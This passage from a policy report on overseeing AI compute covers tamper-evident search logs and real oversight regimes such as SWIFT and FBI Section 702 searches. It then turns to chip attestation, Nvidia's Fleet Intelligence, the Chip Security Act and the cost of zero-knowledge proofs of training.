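The office sends out only the root. To prove later that D is in the log, it supplies D, c and p. The person checking computes d from D, then q from c and d, then the root from p and q, and compares the result with the root received earlier. They learn nothing about A, B or C, as long as each entry contains a long random number to prevent guessing. Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of 32,768 entries needs 15 hashes.

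A Merkle tree suits delayed notice. Customer 42 could receive a copy of entry D with the two hashes and confirm that the search was in the log, without learning whom else the regulator had looked up. The customer could not confirm that the log contains no second search about it, because that requires somebody to read every entry. Web browsers rely on public logs built this way, which website owners can watch for certificates falsely issued in their names. A regulator cannot publish its log, so the outside reader has to check the entries for all customers.

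### Public traces of secret orders

US courts often order technology companies to hand over a user's data and keep the order secret. Google alone received 27,850 requests from American law enforcement in 2016, covering 57,392 accounts. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, complained that courts forget about sealed orders, so temporary secrecy becomes permanent, and that hardly anyone appeals. Users can't appeal orders they don't know about, and companies save money by complying.

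*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) presents a system for these orders that uses a public ledger, to which participants add entries that nobody can delete. A judge who issues an order posts the date its secrecy ends and a commitment to the order, which is a code that fixes the text without revealing it. When the agency sends the order to a company, it posts a commitment to its request, with a zero-knowledge proof that the request matches a judge's order. The company checks the judge's signature and the ledger, hands over the data, and posts a similar proof that it stayed within the order. After the secrecy date, anyone can ask the court for the text and check it against the commitment.

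The judges can also publish totals without showing one another their figures. Each judge splits a figure into twelve random-looking parts and sends one part to each of twelve regional appeals courts, which together calculate the total. In a test, this took less than 20 seconds for 1,000 judges. Counting the judges who had issued more than a given number of orders took up to tens of minutes. The proofs are 287 bytes long and take at most a third of a second to check.

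A compute law could require such ledger entries whenever a court orders a provider to hand over a customer file. But Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that no technology can force people to log what they really did. If an agency and a company collude, they can post nothing. In that case, the paper relies on the trial judge to ask for the entries before admitting the data as evidence. This safeguard would be weaker for compute, since a regulator can use what it learns to refuse a license or pressure a company without a trial.

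The entries can also warn the people under investigation. In a low-crime area, simply learning that the local judge has approved surveillance could alert a criminal organization. The paper proposes letting a judge sign anonymously as one of a group of courts, and proving only that a request matches one of up to 1,000 recent orders. A compute regulator might obtain ten orders a year, which is too few to hide one among the others.

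### Overseers at the SWIFT program

SWIFT, a Belgian company, carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury began ordering it to hand over messages for use against terrorism. SWIFT moved its European messages to servers in Europe in 2010, so the United States needed an agreement with the EU, which took effect that August. The Treasury still receives the messages in bulk, and the agreement protects them mainly by controlling searches. Analysts must enter the suspect's link to terrorism before the system will run a search. Three full-time overseers appointed by SWIFT and one appointed by the European Commission can watch searches in real time, demand more justification and block them.

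The European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022) covers December 2018 to November 2021. Analysts made 29,807 searches, or about 40 per working day, and the overseers checked all of them within one working day. They questioned 697 (2.3%) and blocked 114 (0.4%) because the search terms were too broad. They also examined 508 requests from European authorities, 44 of which did not contain enough information to establish a link to terrorism. The low share of blocked searches may mean that analysts were careful because they knew they were being watched, or that the overseers were lenient.

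The joint reviews, in which European and American officials check the whole arrangement every few years, are less convincing. The first concentrated on whether the agreed mechanisms were in place, according to the European Parliament's *EU/USA Agreement* (2011). In the 2022 review, the European team could see the logs of all searches, chose 20 at random for closer study, and found no violations. If 1% of the searches, about 300, had broken the rules, a sample of 20 would have had an 82% chance of missing them all. Team members signed non-disclosure agreements backed by criminal or civil penalties. The Treasury read the report before publication to remove sensitive information, and declined to disclose how many messages it receives.

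Europol, the EU's police agency, has a conflict of interest. It verifies that each American request for bulk data is as narrow as possible, but it also receives almost half of the leads from the resulting searches. In 2011 the body that then supervised Europol's data protection found the requests too vague to assess. The supporting documents have since grown to an average of 136 pages. Europol approved all 33 requests in the latest review period without having to ask for more information.

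Overseers can see only the searches made inside the program. In October 2013 the European Parliament called for the agreement to be suspended after reports, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had access to SWIFT's network by other means. The Commission kept the agreement after consulting the United States, which has since repeated its assurance that it obtains SWIFT's European data only through the program.

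### The FBI's searches for Americans

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. Some of those foreigners are in contact with Americans, so the data include Americans' messages and calls too. The FBI can search its share of the data by an American's name, phone number or email address, and it counts these searches each year.

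| Year ending in November | FBI searches for Americans |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The first two figures come from The Record's *New data shows increase in FBI searches of Americans’ data last year* (2026). The rest come from the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issues on behalf of the US intelligence agencies.

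A search had to be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. A Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court opinion released in 2023 described more than 278,000 searches that broke the rules. FBI staff had looked up suspects in the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol and people arrested at the 2020 protests over the killing of George Floyd. One batch covered more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Justice Department reviewers found that only eight of the search terms had sufficient ties to foreign influence.

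Many searches had been careless, partly because the FBI's systems included the foreign-intelligence data by default. The FBI changed the default in 2021 and tightened its approval rules. In April 2024 Congress wrote these measures into law and added to them. FBI staff must now choose to include the data, give a written reason, and get approval from a supervisor or attorney before searching for an American. The Justice Department must audit every such search within 180 days. The law also banned searches meant only to find evidence of ordinary crimes, except to meet legal duties to disclose evidence or to respond to a threat of death or serious harm.

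The largest fall, 96% in a single year, came after the change of default and two years before the new law. The change of default therefore looks like the most effective reform, and it was probably also the cheapest, though some of the fall would have happened anyway. About 1.9 million of the 2021 searches came from large batches concerning hackers' attempts to break into critical infrastructure. ODNI attributes the recent low numbers to technical and policy controls and to individuals' caution about the new rules. That caution may also have discouraged some useful searches, but the totals don't show whether it did.

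Search totals also depend on the counting rules. The FBI counts a search term once, however often its staff use it, so 50 searches for one American can add only one to the total. But if one term in a batch of 50 concerns an American, the FBI counts all 50. A compute regulator should publish both the number of companies it looked up and the number of searches.

The Justice Department's inspector general reported in October 2025 that the widespread misuse had ended, but also that FBI staff had used a filter to find surveillance targets' communications with particular Americans, which the FBI had not been recording or counting as searches. Tamper-evident logs would not have helped, because the system made no log entries for these searches.

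### What a log cannot prevent

The FBI's records let reviewers detect and measure the misuse, but the public learned of it two to three years later. The SWIFT overseers stop a bad search the same day or the next, and the Treasury does not pass on results until their review is finished. A log probably deters misuse best when the review is this quick and officials know it covers every search.

Neither kind of review stops searches that are lawful but broad. In the phone-records program described earlier, court-approved requests about a few targets still produced hundreds of millions of records. The permitted purposes can also widen. The 2024 law that tightened the rules for FBI searches also added international drug trafficking to the definition of foreign intelligence. The court approved collection for that purpose in April 2025, so searches about drugs now appear in the log with a valid reason.

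The equivalent for compute would be search C, which takes up one line in the log but could return dozens of customers. The system could at first show the official only the number of matches and require a second approval before revealing more than, say, five names.

A search log also shows little about what happens to data afterwards. The Treasury deletes unopened SWIFT messages after five years, but a looser rule applies to any message that an analyst has opened, even for a few seconds. The European Commission reports that its team received no assurance that the Treasury ever deletes opened messages. In the same three years, the Treasury gave European authorities 58,729 leads, each summarizing a payment. Its log cannot show what police forces did with them.

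In 2020 the Treasury discovered a copy of messages that should already have been deleted. Staff had accidentally saved it while moving data to new storage, even though outside auditors were watching. Analysts could not search the copy, so it would never have appeared in a search log. Auditors therefore need a separate record of copies and backups.

Copying is an even harder problem with compute records, because the valuable information can fit in a sentence. An official who reads that a laboratory has rented 33,000 H100s since March can repeat it from memory. The log can only narrow the list of people who might have leaked it.

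### The log as a list of suspects

A good log records whom the regulator suspects and why. If an entry such as "ownership file of customer 17, possible Chinese parent" leaked, customer 17 would know to restructure, and a foreign intelligence service would know which of its front companies had been discovered. In 2024 US investigators found that hackers linked to China had broken into American telephone companies, including systems that carry out court-ordered wiretaps. The hackers reportedly obtained information about which numbers the authorities were monitoring.

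The regulator can reduce this risk by writing only a case number in the log and keeping the full reasons in the case file, which the reviewer can read on request. The ombudsman needs to store only the hashes. If the regulator sends a hash after each search, the timing shows when it is busy. Sending one hash every evening, including on days without searches, avoids this.

### An office with fifty searches a year

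A compute-oversight office would be tiny compared with the FBI or the Treasury's program. If a few dozen companies cross the threshold, the office might make 50 searches a year, and an outside reviewer could spend half a day on each. Sampling and the FBI's batch tool would be unnecessary.

Other controls work less well at that scale. Auditors of a large agency can compare thousands of employees and notice one who searches far more than the rest, but five officials are too few for that comparison. The five also approve one another's requests and probably share an office, so approval should come from another institution. Published totals also reveal more. If the office reports that it opened one ownership file in 2028, and a laboratory lost a contract that spring, competitors will infer that the file was the laboratory's. The office could instead publish a range, such as "fewer than ten", after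 a year's delay.

The small office's clearest advantage is that it can more easily notify those whose records it searches. Nobody had brought a claim in the United States under the SWIFT agreement by the 2022 review, and people who never learn of a search have little reason to bring one. A compute customer is usually a company with a known address and its own lawyers. If it learned a year later that the regulator had read its file, it could demand the reason and go to court, and officials would know that when they made the search. The regulator should be able to postpone the notice during an open inquiry, but only with the outside reviewer's consent.

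The reviewer must also be hard to remove. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board examined both the phone-records program and the SWIFT program in 2020. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed three of its members, leaving it with one, too few to open new investigations. The SWIFT overseers are better protected from removal because a company and a foreign authority appoint them, not the US government.

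## Can chips certify a workload without revealing it?

The regulator needs search logs and reviewers because it holds records that someone could misuse. Attestation, a signed statement by hardware about its identity, its software or the work it did, could make some of those records unnecessary. Instead of an invoice with the customer's prices and dates, the regulator might receive one signed line stating that 33,000 chips performed 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. Today's AI chips can sign statements about their identity and built-in software, but they cannot yet do so reliably for the amount of work they have done.

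### How a chip signs a statement

Attestation involves a chip, its maker and a verifier, meaning whoever wants to know something about the chip.

1. At the factory, the maker puts a secret number, the private key, into the chip, typically by burning microscopic fuses. The maker then signs a certificate that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip of a certain model. Software on the chip should be able to use the private key but never read it.
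2. Each time the chip starts, it hashes every layer of its built-in software (firmware) before running it. These hashes are called measurements.
3. The verifier sends a fresh random number, called a challenge.
4. The chip signs the measurements and the challenge together with its private key.
5. The verifier checks the signature against the certificate, and the measurements against the values the maker has published for unmodified firmware.

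As a toy example, let the private key be 7 and the public key be the pair 3 and 33. The chip hashes its measurements together with the challenge and gets 5. To sign the hash, it raises 5 to the 7th power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 14. The verifier raises 14 to the 3rd power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 5, which matches the hash it has calculated itself. If the next day's challenge changes the hash to 8, yesterday's signature still gives 5, so the owner cannot reuse an old report after altering the firmware. Anyone could work out the private key from numbers this small, but real keys are far too long for that.

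The verifier learns the chip's model, firmware version and security settings, but nothing about the customer's code or data. It also learns which individual chip signed, because each chip has its own certificate. A regulator with the maker's sales records could therefore tell whose data center the chip was in.

### What confidential computing certifies

Attestation is already in commercial use as part of confidential computing, which protects a customer from its cloud provider. The customer's software runs in a protected area of the processor called a trusted execution environment. On a server with AI chips, the main processor and the AI chip each have such an area and encrypt the data that passes between them. The customer requests attestation reports from both processors and sends the key to its model weights only if both reports pass.

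Nvidia has offered attestation on its AI chips since the H100. The chip's report covers its identity, firmware and security settings, and the main processor's report adds a hash of the software that started in the protected area. Customers use these reports to check the provider. Under oversight, the customer would instead have to prove something to the provider or the regulator.

A regulator could already make some use of trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor. Suppose it approves a safety-testing program and publishes the program's hash. A developer runs the program on its model inside the protected area, and the processor signs the program's hash, a hash of the model's weights and the test score. The regulator learns that the approved test ran and what the model scored, without seeing the weights. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists this use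 and two others: showing that a developer did not use a prohibited dataset, and that its training compute stayed below a threshold.

Certifying a workload by its hash works best with a fixed program that the regulator has read. Laboratories change their training code constantly, and the hash of an unfamiliar program is useless to a regulator. If the program is public, the regulator can identify it by hashing every public program and comparing the results, as it could with hashed company identifiers.

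Confidential computing also makes ordinary oversight harder. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer it, and that Amazon's version is designed so that no employee can access customer data. The H100's confidential mode switches off the chip's performance counters because their readings could reveal something about the workload. The provider keeps its billing records and measurements taken outside the chip but loses the counter readings, which help it classify a job. Banning confidential computing for large customers would restore those readings but make the weights of the most capable models easier to steal. A better rule would let customers use it if the protected area reports the few facts the regulator needs.

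### The facts a chip cannot yet certify

The first of these facts is how much computation the chip has done. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the H100 already has counters for FLOP, instructions, memory use and traffic between chips. Engineers built them for debugging, and firmware can read them freely. To serve as evidence, a counter would need to keep a running total that survives restarts and that the owner cannot reset, and the chip would need to sign that total with its private key.

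How often the verifier reads the counters affects privacy. Hourly readings would show when a run paused, failed or restarted, which a competitor would like to know. Two readings, at the start and end of a rental, would show only the total. A program in a protected area could add up the chips' signed totals and pass on only the sum, so the regulator would not see how many chips the customer used.

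The regulator doesn't need to know which chip signed, either. Direct anonymous attestation, which Ernie Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen published in 2004, lets a chip prove that it belongs to a group of genuine chips without revealing which one it is. With this anonymity, an operator could submit one chip's total twice or leave out a busy chip. To prevent double submission, each chip can add a code that changes every month, which exposes duplicates within the month but doesn't let anyone follow the chip from one month to the next. Leaving chips out is harder to prevent, and the regulator would have to compare the number of reports with the number of chips the operator bought.

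The second fact is how many chips work together, which the export rule of November 2026 depends on. Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation extends confidential computing to a whole rack, with one attestation for dozens of processors and the switches between them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published in April 2026, is out of date for this hardware because it describes confidential computing on AI chips as limited to one chip at a time. A cluster of 33,000 chips would fill about 460 of these 72-chip racks. Engineers also still lack a standard way to prove that the separate parts in a report belong to the same machine.

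The third is the type of workload, for which Sastry and colleagues proposed a method.

### Four proposals

Sastry and colleagues list "privacy-preserving workload monitoring", alongside required reports and a chip registry, as a way to give governments more insight into AI development. It would classify a workload without exposing its contents. One way to build it is to run a classifier like those described earlier inside the protected area, where it can read the chip's counters, and release only a label such as "training, about 2 × 10^25 FLOP". The provider could then classify confidential workloads too. The label would be only as reliable as the classifier, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that nobody has systematically tested classifiers against customers who disguise their work. Sastry and colleagues want to exclude small-scale computing from any such monitoring.

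Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 to check the training itself. A neural network's weights change throughout training, and each chip holds some of them in its memory. The chip's firmware would occasionally take a snapshot of these weights, hash it and log the hash. Weights consist of billions of numbers, so an inspector couldn't recover them from the hash by guessing, as they could with a company identifier. The developer would keep full copies of the weights from its declared runs, along with a record of the training data used at each stage.

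When an inspector picks a chip, the developer must produce weights that match the logged hash and show that the declared training would produce them. The developer loads an earlier copy of the weights and the data for the next stretch of training onto a neutral cluster that both sides trust. The cluster repeats that stretch and checks that the result is close to the later copy. It doesn't require an exact match because chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. The inspector learns whether the chip did declared work, but the weights and data never leave the neutral cluster. If the weights on a chip stay the same from one snapshot to the next, the chip is probably running a finished model.

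Inspectors would need few samples to find a large run. If a company has 100,000 chips and uses 33,000 for an undeclared run, checking nine chips at random gives a 97% chance of finding at least one that took part. For a run on 1,000 chips, they would need to check about 300 for a 95% chance. Shavit's method needs new firmware, protected by the measured start-up described above, but may not need new chips. Its weak point is the comparison between log and training record. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that Shavit left secure and efficient protocols for this step to future work.

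In 2025 James Petrie, Onni Aarne and colleagues published a series of reports on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", which require new hardware. The design would put a second, small processor next to the AI chip, inside a sealed enclosure. This guarantee processor handles everything that enters or leaves the chip, so it can count FLOP, avoid counting the same work twice and record hashes of the training data. If someone opens the enclosure, the processor erases its keys and can permanently disable the chip by blowing fuses. The guarantees are called "flexible" because the processor's rules can be updated. A regulator could receive a signed answer to a narrow question, such as whether a run stayed below 10^26 FLOP.

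Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and think strong physical protection could take several years. Nobody has published how much routing all of a chip's traffic through another processor would slow the chip. Aarne and others estimate that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to build such features into chips, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. If work began in January 2027, enough chips would have them between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034.

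Petrie has also designed a simpler meter, made of thousands of tiny blocks spread across the chip. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Each block holds an allowance that shrinks as the chip works, and the chip stops when the allowance runs out. The regulator knows how much compute it has authorized and does not need a log of how the customer used it. The same design lets the regulator switch the chip off by withholding the next allowance.

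The fourth proposal is to combine several methods, since any one of them may fail. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 report on treaties between states, combines six that are largely independent. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programs. If each method missed a violation 30% of the time and the failures were unrelated, all six would miss it less than once in 1,000 cases. The failures would be related if one company made both the chips and the monitoring devices, or one government appointed all the inspectors.

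| Proposal | What the regulator learns | Hardware change | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy-preserving workload monitoring | Type and rough size of a workload | None for a basic version; signed counters for a strong one | Classifiers exist, but nobody has tested them against disguise |
| Weight snapshots | Whether sampled chips did declared work | New protected firmware | The checking protocols are unfinished |
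| Guarantee processor | Answers to set questions about FLOP, data or rules | An extra processor and a sealed enclosure for each chip | A design, several years from use |
| Layers of verification | The same facts from several independent sources | Varies by layer | Staff interviews and inspections are possible now; the devices need development |

None of the four guarantees anything about chips the regulator doesn't know of, so showing that no other run took place is a separate problem.

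### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

The largest working example so far is Fleet Intelligence, a maintenance tool that Nvidia presented in December 2025 and made generally available in 2026. It helps data centers find overheating, underused or faulty chips. Nvidia says a small program on each server sends readings to an Nvidia cloud service. Once a day or on demand, the program also collects signed measurements from the chips. An Nvidia verification service compares these with the expected values and returns only a pass or fail.

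Nvidia originally said that data centers could choose whether to use the tool. It could only read data, and it included no tracking hardware, kill switches or back doors, according to Converge Digest. On 30 November 2026 the company announced that some AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use it, so that Nvidia could verify which chips they have, and where, for Commerce Department audits. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia will also visit customers after delivery, but it has not disclosed how it will enforce the rules or what the penalties are, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

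The pass-or-fail result is a good example of data minimization, but the tool also streams data on power, utilization and the links between chips, from which Nvidia could estimate how busy each operator is. An export-control audit needs the chip's identity and country, not these readings. The program is open source, so operators can at least see what it collects. Nvidia could offer a version without these readings for audits, which operators would have fewer reasons to resist.

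The tool went from optional to compulsory for some customers within a year. Trask and colleagues' "flow governance" is meant to prevent this kind of change. Nobody outside Nvidia had to agree to the change, and customers who accepted the tool for maintenance in spring had only Nvidia's own description to assure them that it would stay a maintenance tool.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require something similar. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, responds to the smuggling of advanced chips to China. The version a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to show whether a chip has been "illegally diverted to destinations of concern" (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

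The mechanism can be outside the chip. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, lists inspections of data centers, sworn declarations by companies, and a signal that the chip sends when it connects. The signal is the hardest of these to evade, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, concluded in September that it was also the cheapest. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that the bill asks for "periodic" rather than random inspections, which would give a smuggler time to put the chips back.

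A chip can show roughly where it is by how quickly it answers a signal, because no signal travels faster than light. For example, a trusted server in Singapore could send the chip a challenge and time the signed answer. An answer within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away, since light travels 3,000 kilometers in that time and must make a round trip. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 25 milliseconds. An owner can delay the answer, but this only makes the chip look farther away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The authority would learn roughly where a chip is but nothing about its workload.

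In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, though never in writing, that the company could meet them. Nvidia did not confirm this. By November the bill was part of the Senate's version of the annual defense bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). People who spoke to Eastland for *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* said that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, agreed on 3 December to include the bill in the final text. Both chambers still had to pass the defense bill, as they have every year for half a century.

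The act would do little for the oversight of compute providers. A chip in a Malaysian data center passes a location check whether a local university or a Chinese laboratory is renting it. The November rule covers rental by the Chinese laboratory, but a location signal cannot help enforce it. But the act could make data centers abroad install software that reports signed facts about their chips, and a later law could add a usage count to those facts. Foster plans a bill next year that would go further by requiring advanced chips to verify a license before they connect.

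### Old chips, one manufacturer and the fear of back doors

Fleet Intelligence can attest only Nvidia's two latest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, though it also monitors the older H100. If total AI compute grows about fourfold a year, as Kumar and Manning project, chips installed before a given date will make up only about 6% of the total two years later. But a large H100 cluster will still be able to complete the same runs as before, so for these clusters the regulator will need invoices or inspections as long as the chips work.

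A pass from Fleet Intelligence also depends on Nvidia, which issues the certificates, writes the firmware, publishes the reference values and runs the service that compares them. Nvidia could certify a false chip or change what the firmware measures, and it earns money from the companies it is checking. A regulator could do the comparison itself but would still need Nvidia's certificates and reference values. Petrie and colleagues recommend open-source designs for the guarantee processor, so that outsiders can inspect its logic. Nvidia could also put every firmware version in a public log like those used for website certificates, which would make it hard to secretly give one customer's chips special firmware.

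Foreign governments have reason to worry about this dependence. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chip, citing American plans for location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips have any. The chip's attestation key signs statements and cannot decrypt the customer's data, so attestation is not a back door like the Clipper chip's. A licensing mechanism that can stop a chip is much closer to what critics fear. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring all or most of a group of governments to approve some decisions, though this would make it slower to stop a dangerous run.

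Lu raises a related objection under US law. A duty to build a tool that decrypts customers' work would raise the Fourth Amendment problems discussed earlier and would probably also be compelled speech under the First Amendment. Signed counts from a chip would probably avoid both problems, as long as the law requires only objective figures and not a judgment on whether a model is dangerous.

Physical access is the hardest problem. Researchers have broken some of the protections in commercial trusted execution environments, and a chip's owner can tamper with it in private for as long as they like. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* therefore argues that governance hardware should aim to make tampering evident rather than impossible, as nuclear inspectors do. A chip that erased its key when someone opened it would fail its next attestation, and an inspector could then ask to see the chip.

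How secure attestation must be depends on who might cheat. A state that hides a training run from a treaty partner owns the chips and can take them apart. A cloud customer usually has no physical access to the chips it rents and can attack them only through software. If the regulator trusts the provider to guard its buildings, attestation has to withstand only the customer, and existing hardware comes much closer to that standard. When companies such as Google train on their own chips, the regulator again has to guard against an owner who can take them apart.

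## Can a mathematical proof show compliance without disclosure?

A regulator that relies on signed reports from chips has to trust the chipmaker. A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead, and shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could in principle use one to show that a training run stayed below 10^26 FLOP while keeping its data, code and weights secret. Researchers have built such proofs for small models and for small adjustments to larger ones. Proving a whole frontier run would still take at least a hundred times more computing than the run itself, and a proof about one run cannot show that the developer did no others.

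### From a training step to a short proof

Take a model that predicts an output by multiplying its input by a single weight. The weight starts at 10, and the only training example has the input 2 and the correct output 14.

1. The developer publishes commitments to the data, the program and the starting weight. As in the court ledger described earlier, a commitment fixes a piece of information without revealing it.
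2. The developer rewrites the training step as equations:
   - prediction = weight × input (20 = 10 × 2)
   - error = prediction − correct output (6 = 20 − 14)
   - gradient = error × input (12 = 6 × 2)
   - 4 × new weight = 4 × weight − gradient (28 = 40 − 12)
3. The developer produces a short proof that it knows numbers which match the commitments and satisfy every equation.
4. The regulator checks the proof. It learns that the step was correct, but not that the weight went from 10 to 7.

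A large model needs trillions of such equations per step. Some functions in a neural network do not reduce to adding and multiplying. For these, the developer proves that each pair of input and output appears in a public table (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*).

The proof can be short because a random test catches an error almost anywhere in a large calculation. Suppose a developer claims that multiplying the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the matrix with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8) gives the rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). The last number should be 50. The checker picks two random numbers, say 1 and 3, and multiplies the second matrix by them to get 5 + 18 = 23 and 7 + 24 = 31. Multiplying the first matrix by these results gives 23 + 62 = 85 and 69 + 124 = 193. The claimed matrix gives 19 + 66 = 85 and 43 + 153 = 196 instead of 193, so the claim is false. For matrices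 with 10,000 rows and columns, repeating the calculation takes about 3,000 times as many multiplications as this test.

Proofs for neural networks mostly use a related method called sumcheck, which checks a sum of a billion terms in 30 short rounds of random challenges. In the zero-knowledge version, the developer answers the challenges with masked values, so the checker never sees the matrices.

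### The statement in symbols

Let *W*₀ be the starting weights, *D* the training data, *A* the program and *W*ₙ the weights after *n* steps. The regulator holds a commitment to each of these and sets a maximum number of steps *N* and a FLOP limit *T*. The developer proves that it knows data, code and weights such that:

- the four commitments match *W*₀, *D*, *A* and *W*ₙ;
- *W*ₜ = step(*A*, *W*ₜ₋₁, *B*ₜ) for every *t* from 1 to *n*, where the batch *B*ₜ comes from *D*;
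- *n* ≤ *N*;
- *F*₀ = 0, *F*ₜ = *F*ₜ₋₁ + *f*(*A*, *B*ₜ), and *F*ₙ < *T*.

Here *f* is the number of FLOP in one step, which follows from the sizes of the model and the batch, and *F* is a running total. If every step uses the same number of FLOP, the last condition is *n* × *f* < *T*. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP over roughly 1.2 million steps, or 3.2 × 10^19 per step. With *T* set at 10^26, the regulator would learn that the run was below the limit, but not by how much.

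Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose a running total of this kind in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. The developer would commit to the limit before training, and each later proof would fail if the total exceeded it. They expect that outsiders could infer only the model's number of layers and approximate scale.

### What proofs cost so far

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes Kaizen, a system that proved the training of an image-recognition network with 10 million weights. Each training step on 16 images took 15 minutes to prove. The proof was 1.63 MB regardless of the number of training steps, and took 130 milliseconds to check. *zkDL* (2023) reported proving each step in less than a second for a network with about as many weights, but the two times aren't directly comparable,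 partly because Kaizen's includes combining each step's proof with the previous ones.

*SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) cut the time to prove a full training step to 70 seconds for a similarly sized language model, with 12 million weights. Proofs for larger models have so far been practical only with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. *VeriLoRA* (2025) proves each part of a LoRA step, and Xia and colleagues measured its performance on an Nvidia A100, the generation before the H100.

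| System | What it proves | Weights | Proving time | Chip memory | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One full training step | 10 million | 15 min | Not given | 1.63 MB | 0.13 s |
| SUMMER | One full training step | 12 million | 70 s | Not given | 165 kB | 0.02 s |
| VeriLoRA | One LoRA step on 2,048 tokens | 7 billion | 253 s | 40 GB | Not given | 40 s |
| VeriLoRA | One LoRA step on 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | 327 s | 56 GB | Not given | 47 s |
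| zkLLMPoT | A finished model's score on 512 tokens | 13 billion | 131 s | Not given | Not given | Under 0.5 s |
| zkLLM | One inference | 7 billion | 388 s | Not given | 183 kB | 2.4 s |

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, a 2025 paper, reports faster LoRA steps, at 17 to 31 seconds each, and a 2.6 MB proof covering 10,000 steps. According to Xia and colleagues, however, it does not state the model's size.

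In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to the finished weights before the auditor chooses test texts, then proves how well the committed model predicts them, without proving the training itself. A safety regulator could use this to check a test result without seeing the model, but it doesn't show how many FLOP the training took. The reported time is a sum of separate measurements, since nobody has yet run the whole proof from start to finish.

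Proofs of inference have improved fastest. The zkLLM row comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). Xia and colleagues tested the public version of the same system and estimated about 25 minutes for a model of that size, so timings depend heavily on the setup. *Sable* (2026) takes 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per weight and token on a model with 32 billion weights, or 15 to 24 milliseconds per token. That is 40 to 64 times less than zkLLM, partly because it ran on a faster chip, but Sable does not yet hide the weights. It cites another system, FlashProve, that hides them at a similar speed on an H100.

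### The distance to a frontier run

VeriLoRA's 253 seconds for a 7-billion-weight model can be scaled up to Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The calculation assumes that the measured step covered a single sequence of 2,048 tokens, that cost grows in proportion to both weights and tokens, and that the work divides perfectly among chips:

253 s × (405 ÷ 7) × (15.6 × 10^12 ÷ 2,048) ≈ 1.1 × 10^14 s.

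That is about 3.5 million years on one A100, while the training took about 3,500 H100-years. Finishing the proof during the 78-day run would take more than 16 million A100s. The estimate is also too low, because ordinary training changes all 405 billion weights at every step, whereas LoRA leaves them fixed, so the developer has to commit to them only once.

Other estimates of the overhead vary. Xia and colleagues measured VeriLoRA's slowdown at about 11,000 times, which implies that an ordinary step takes 23 milliseconds. An A100 at peak speed needs about 90 milliseconds just to run 2,048 tokens through a model of that size, so the factor of about 1,000 that VeriLoRA's developers give is more plausible. The 2025 treaty report *Verifying International Agreements on AI* put the overhead of proving training at about 500,000 times. A training step takes roughly three times as much computation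 as inference on the same text, so if a training proof matched FlashProve's speed per unit of work, proving the Llama run would take about 340,000 H100-years, still almost 100 times as much as the training.

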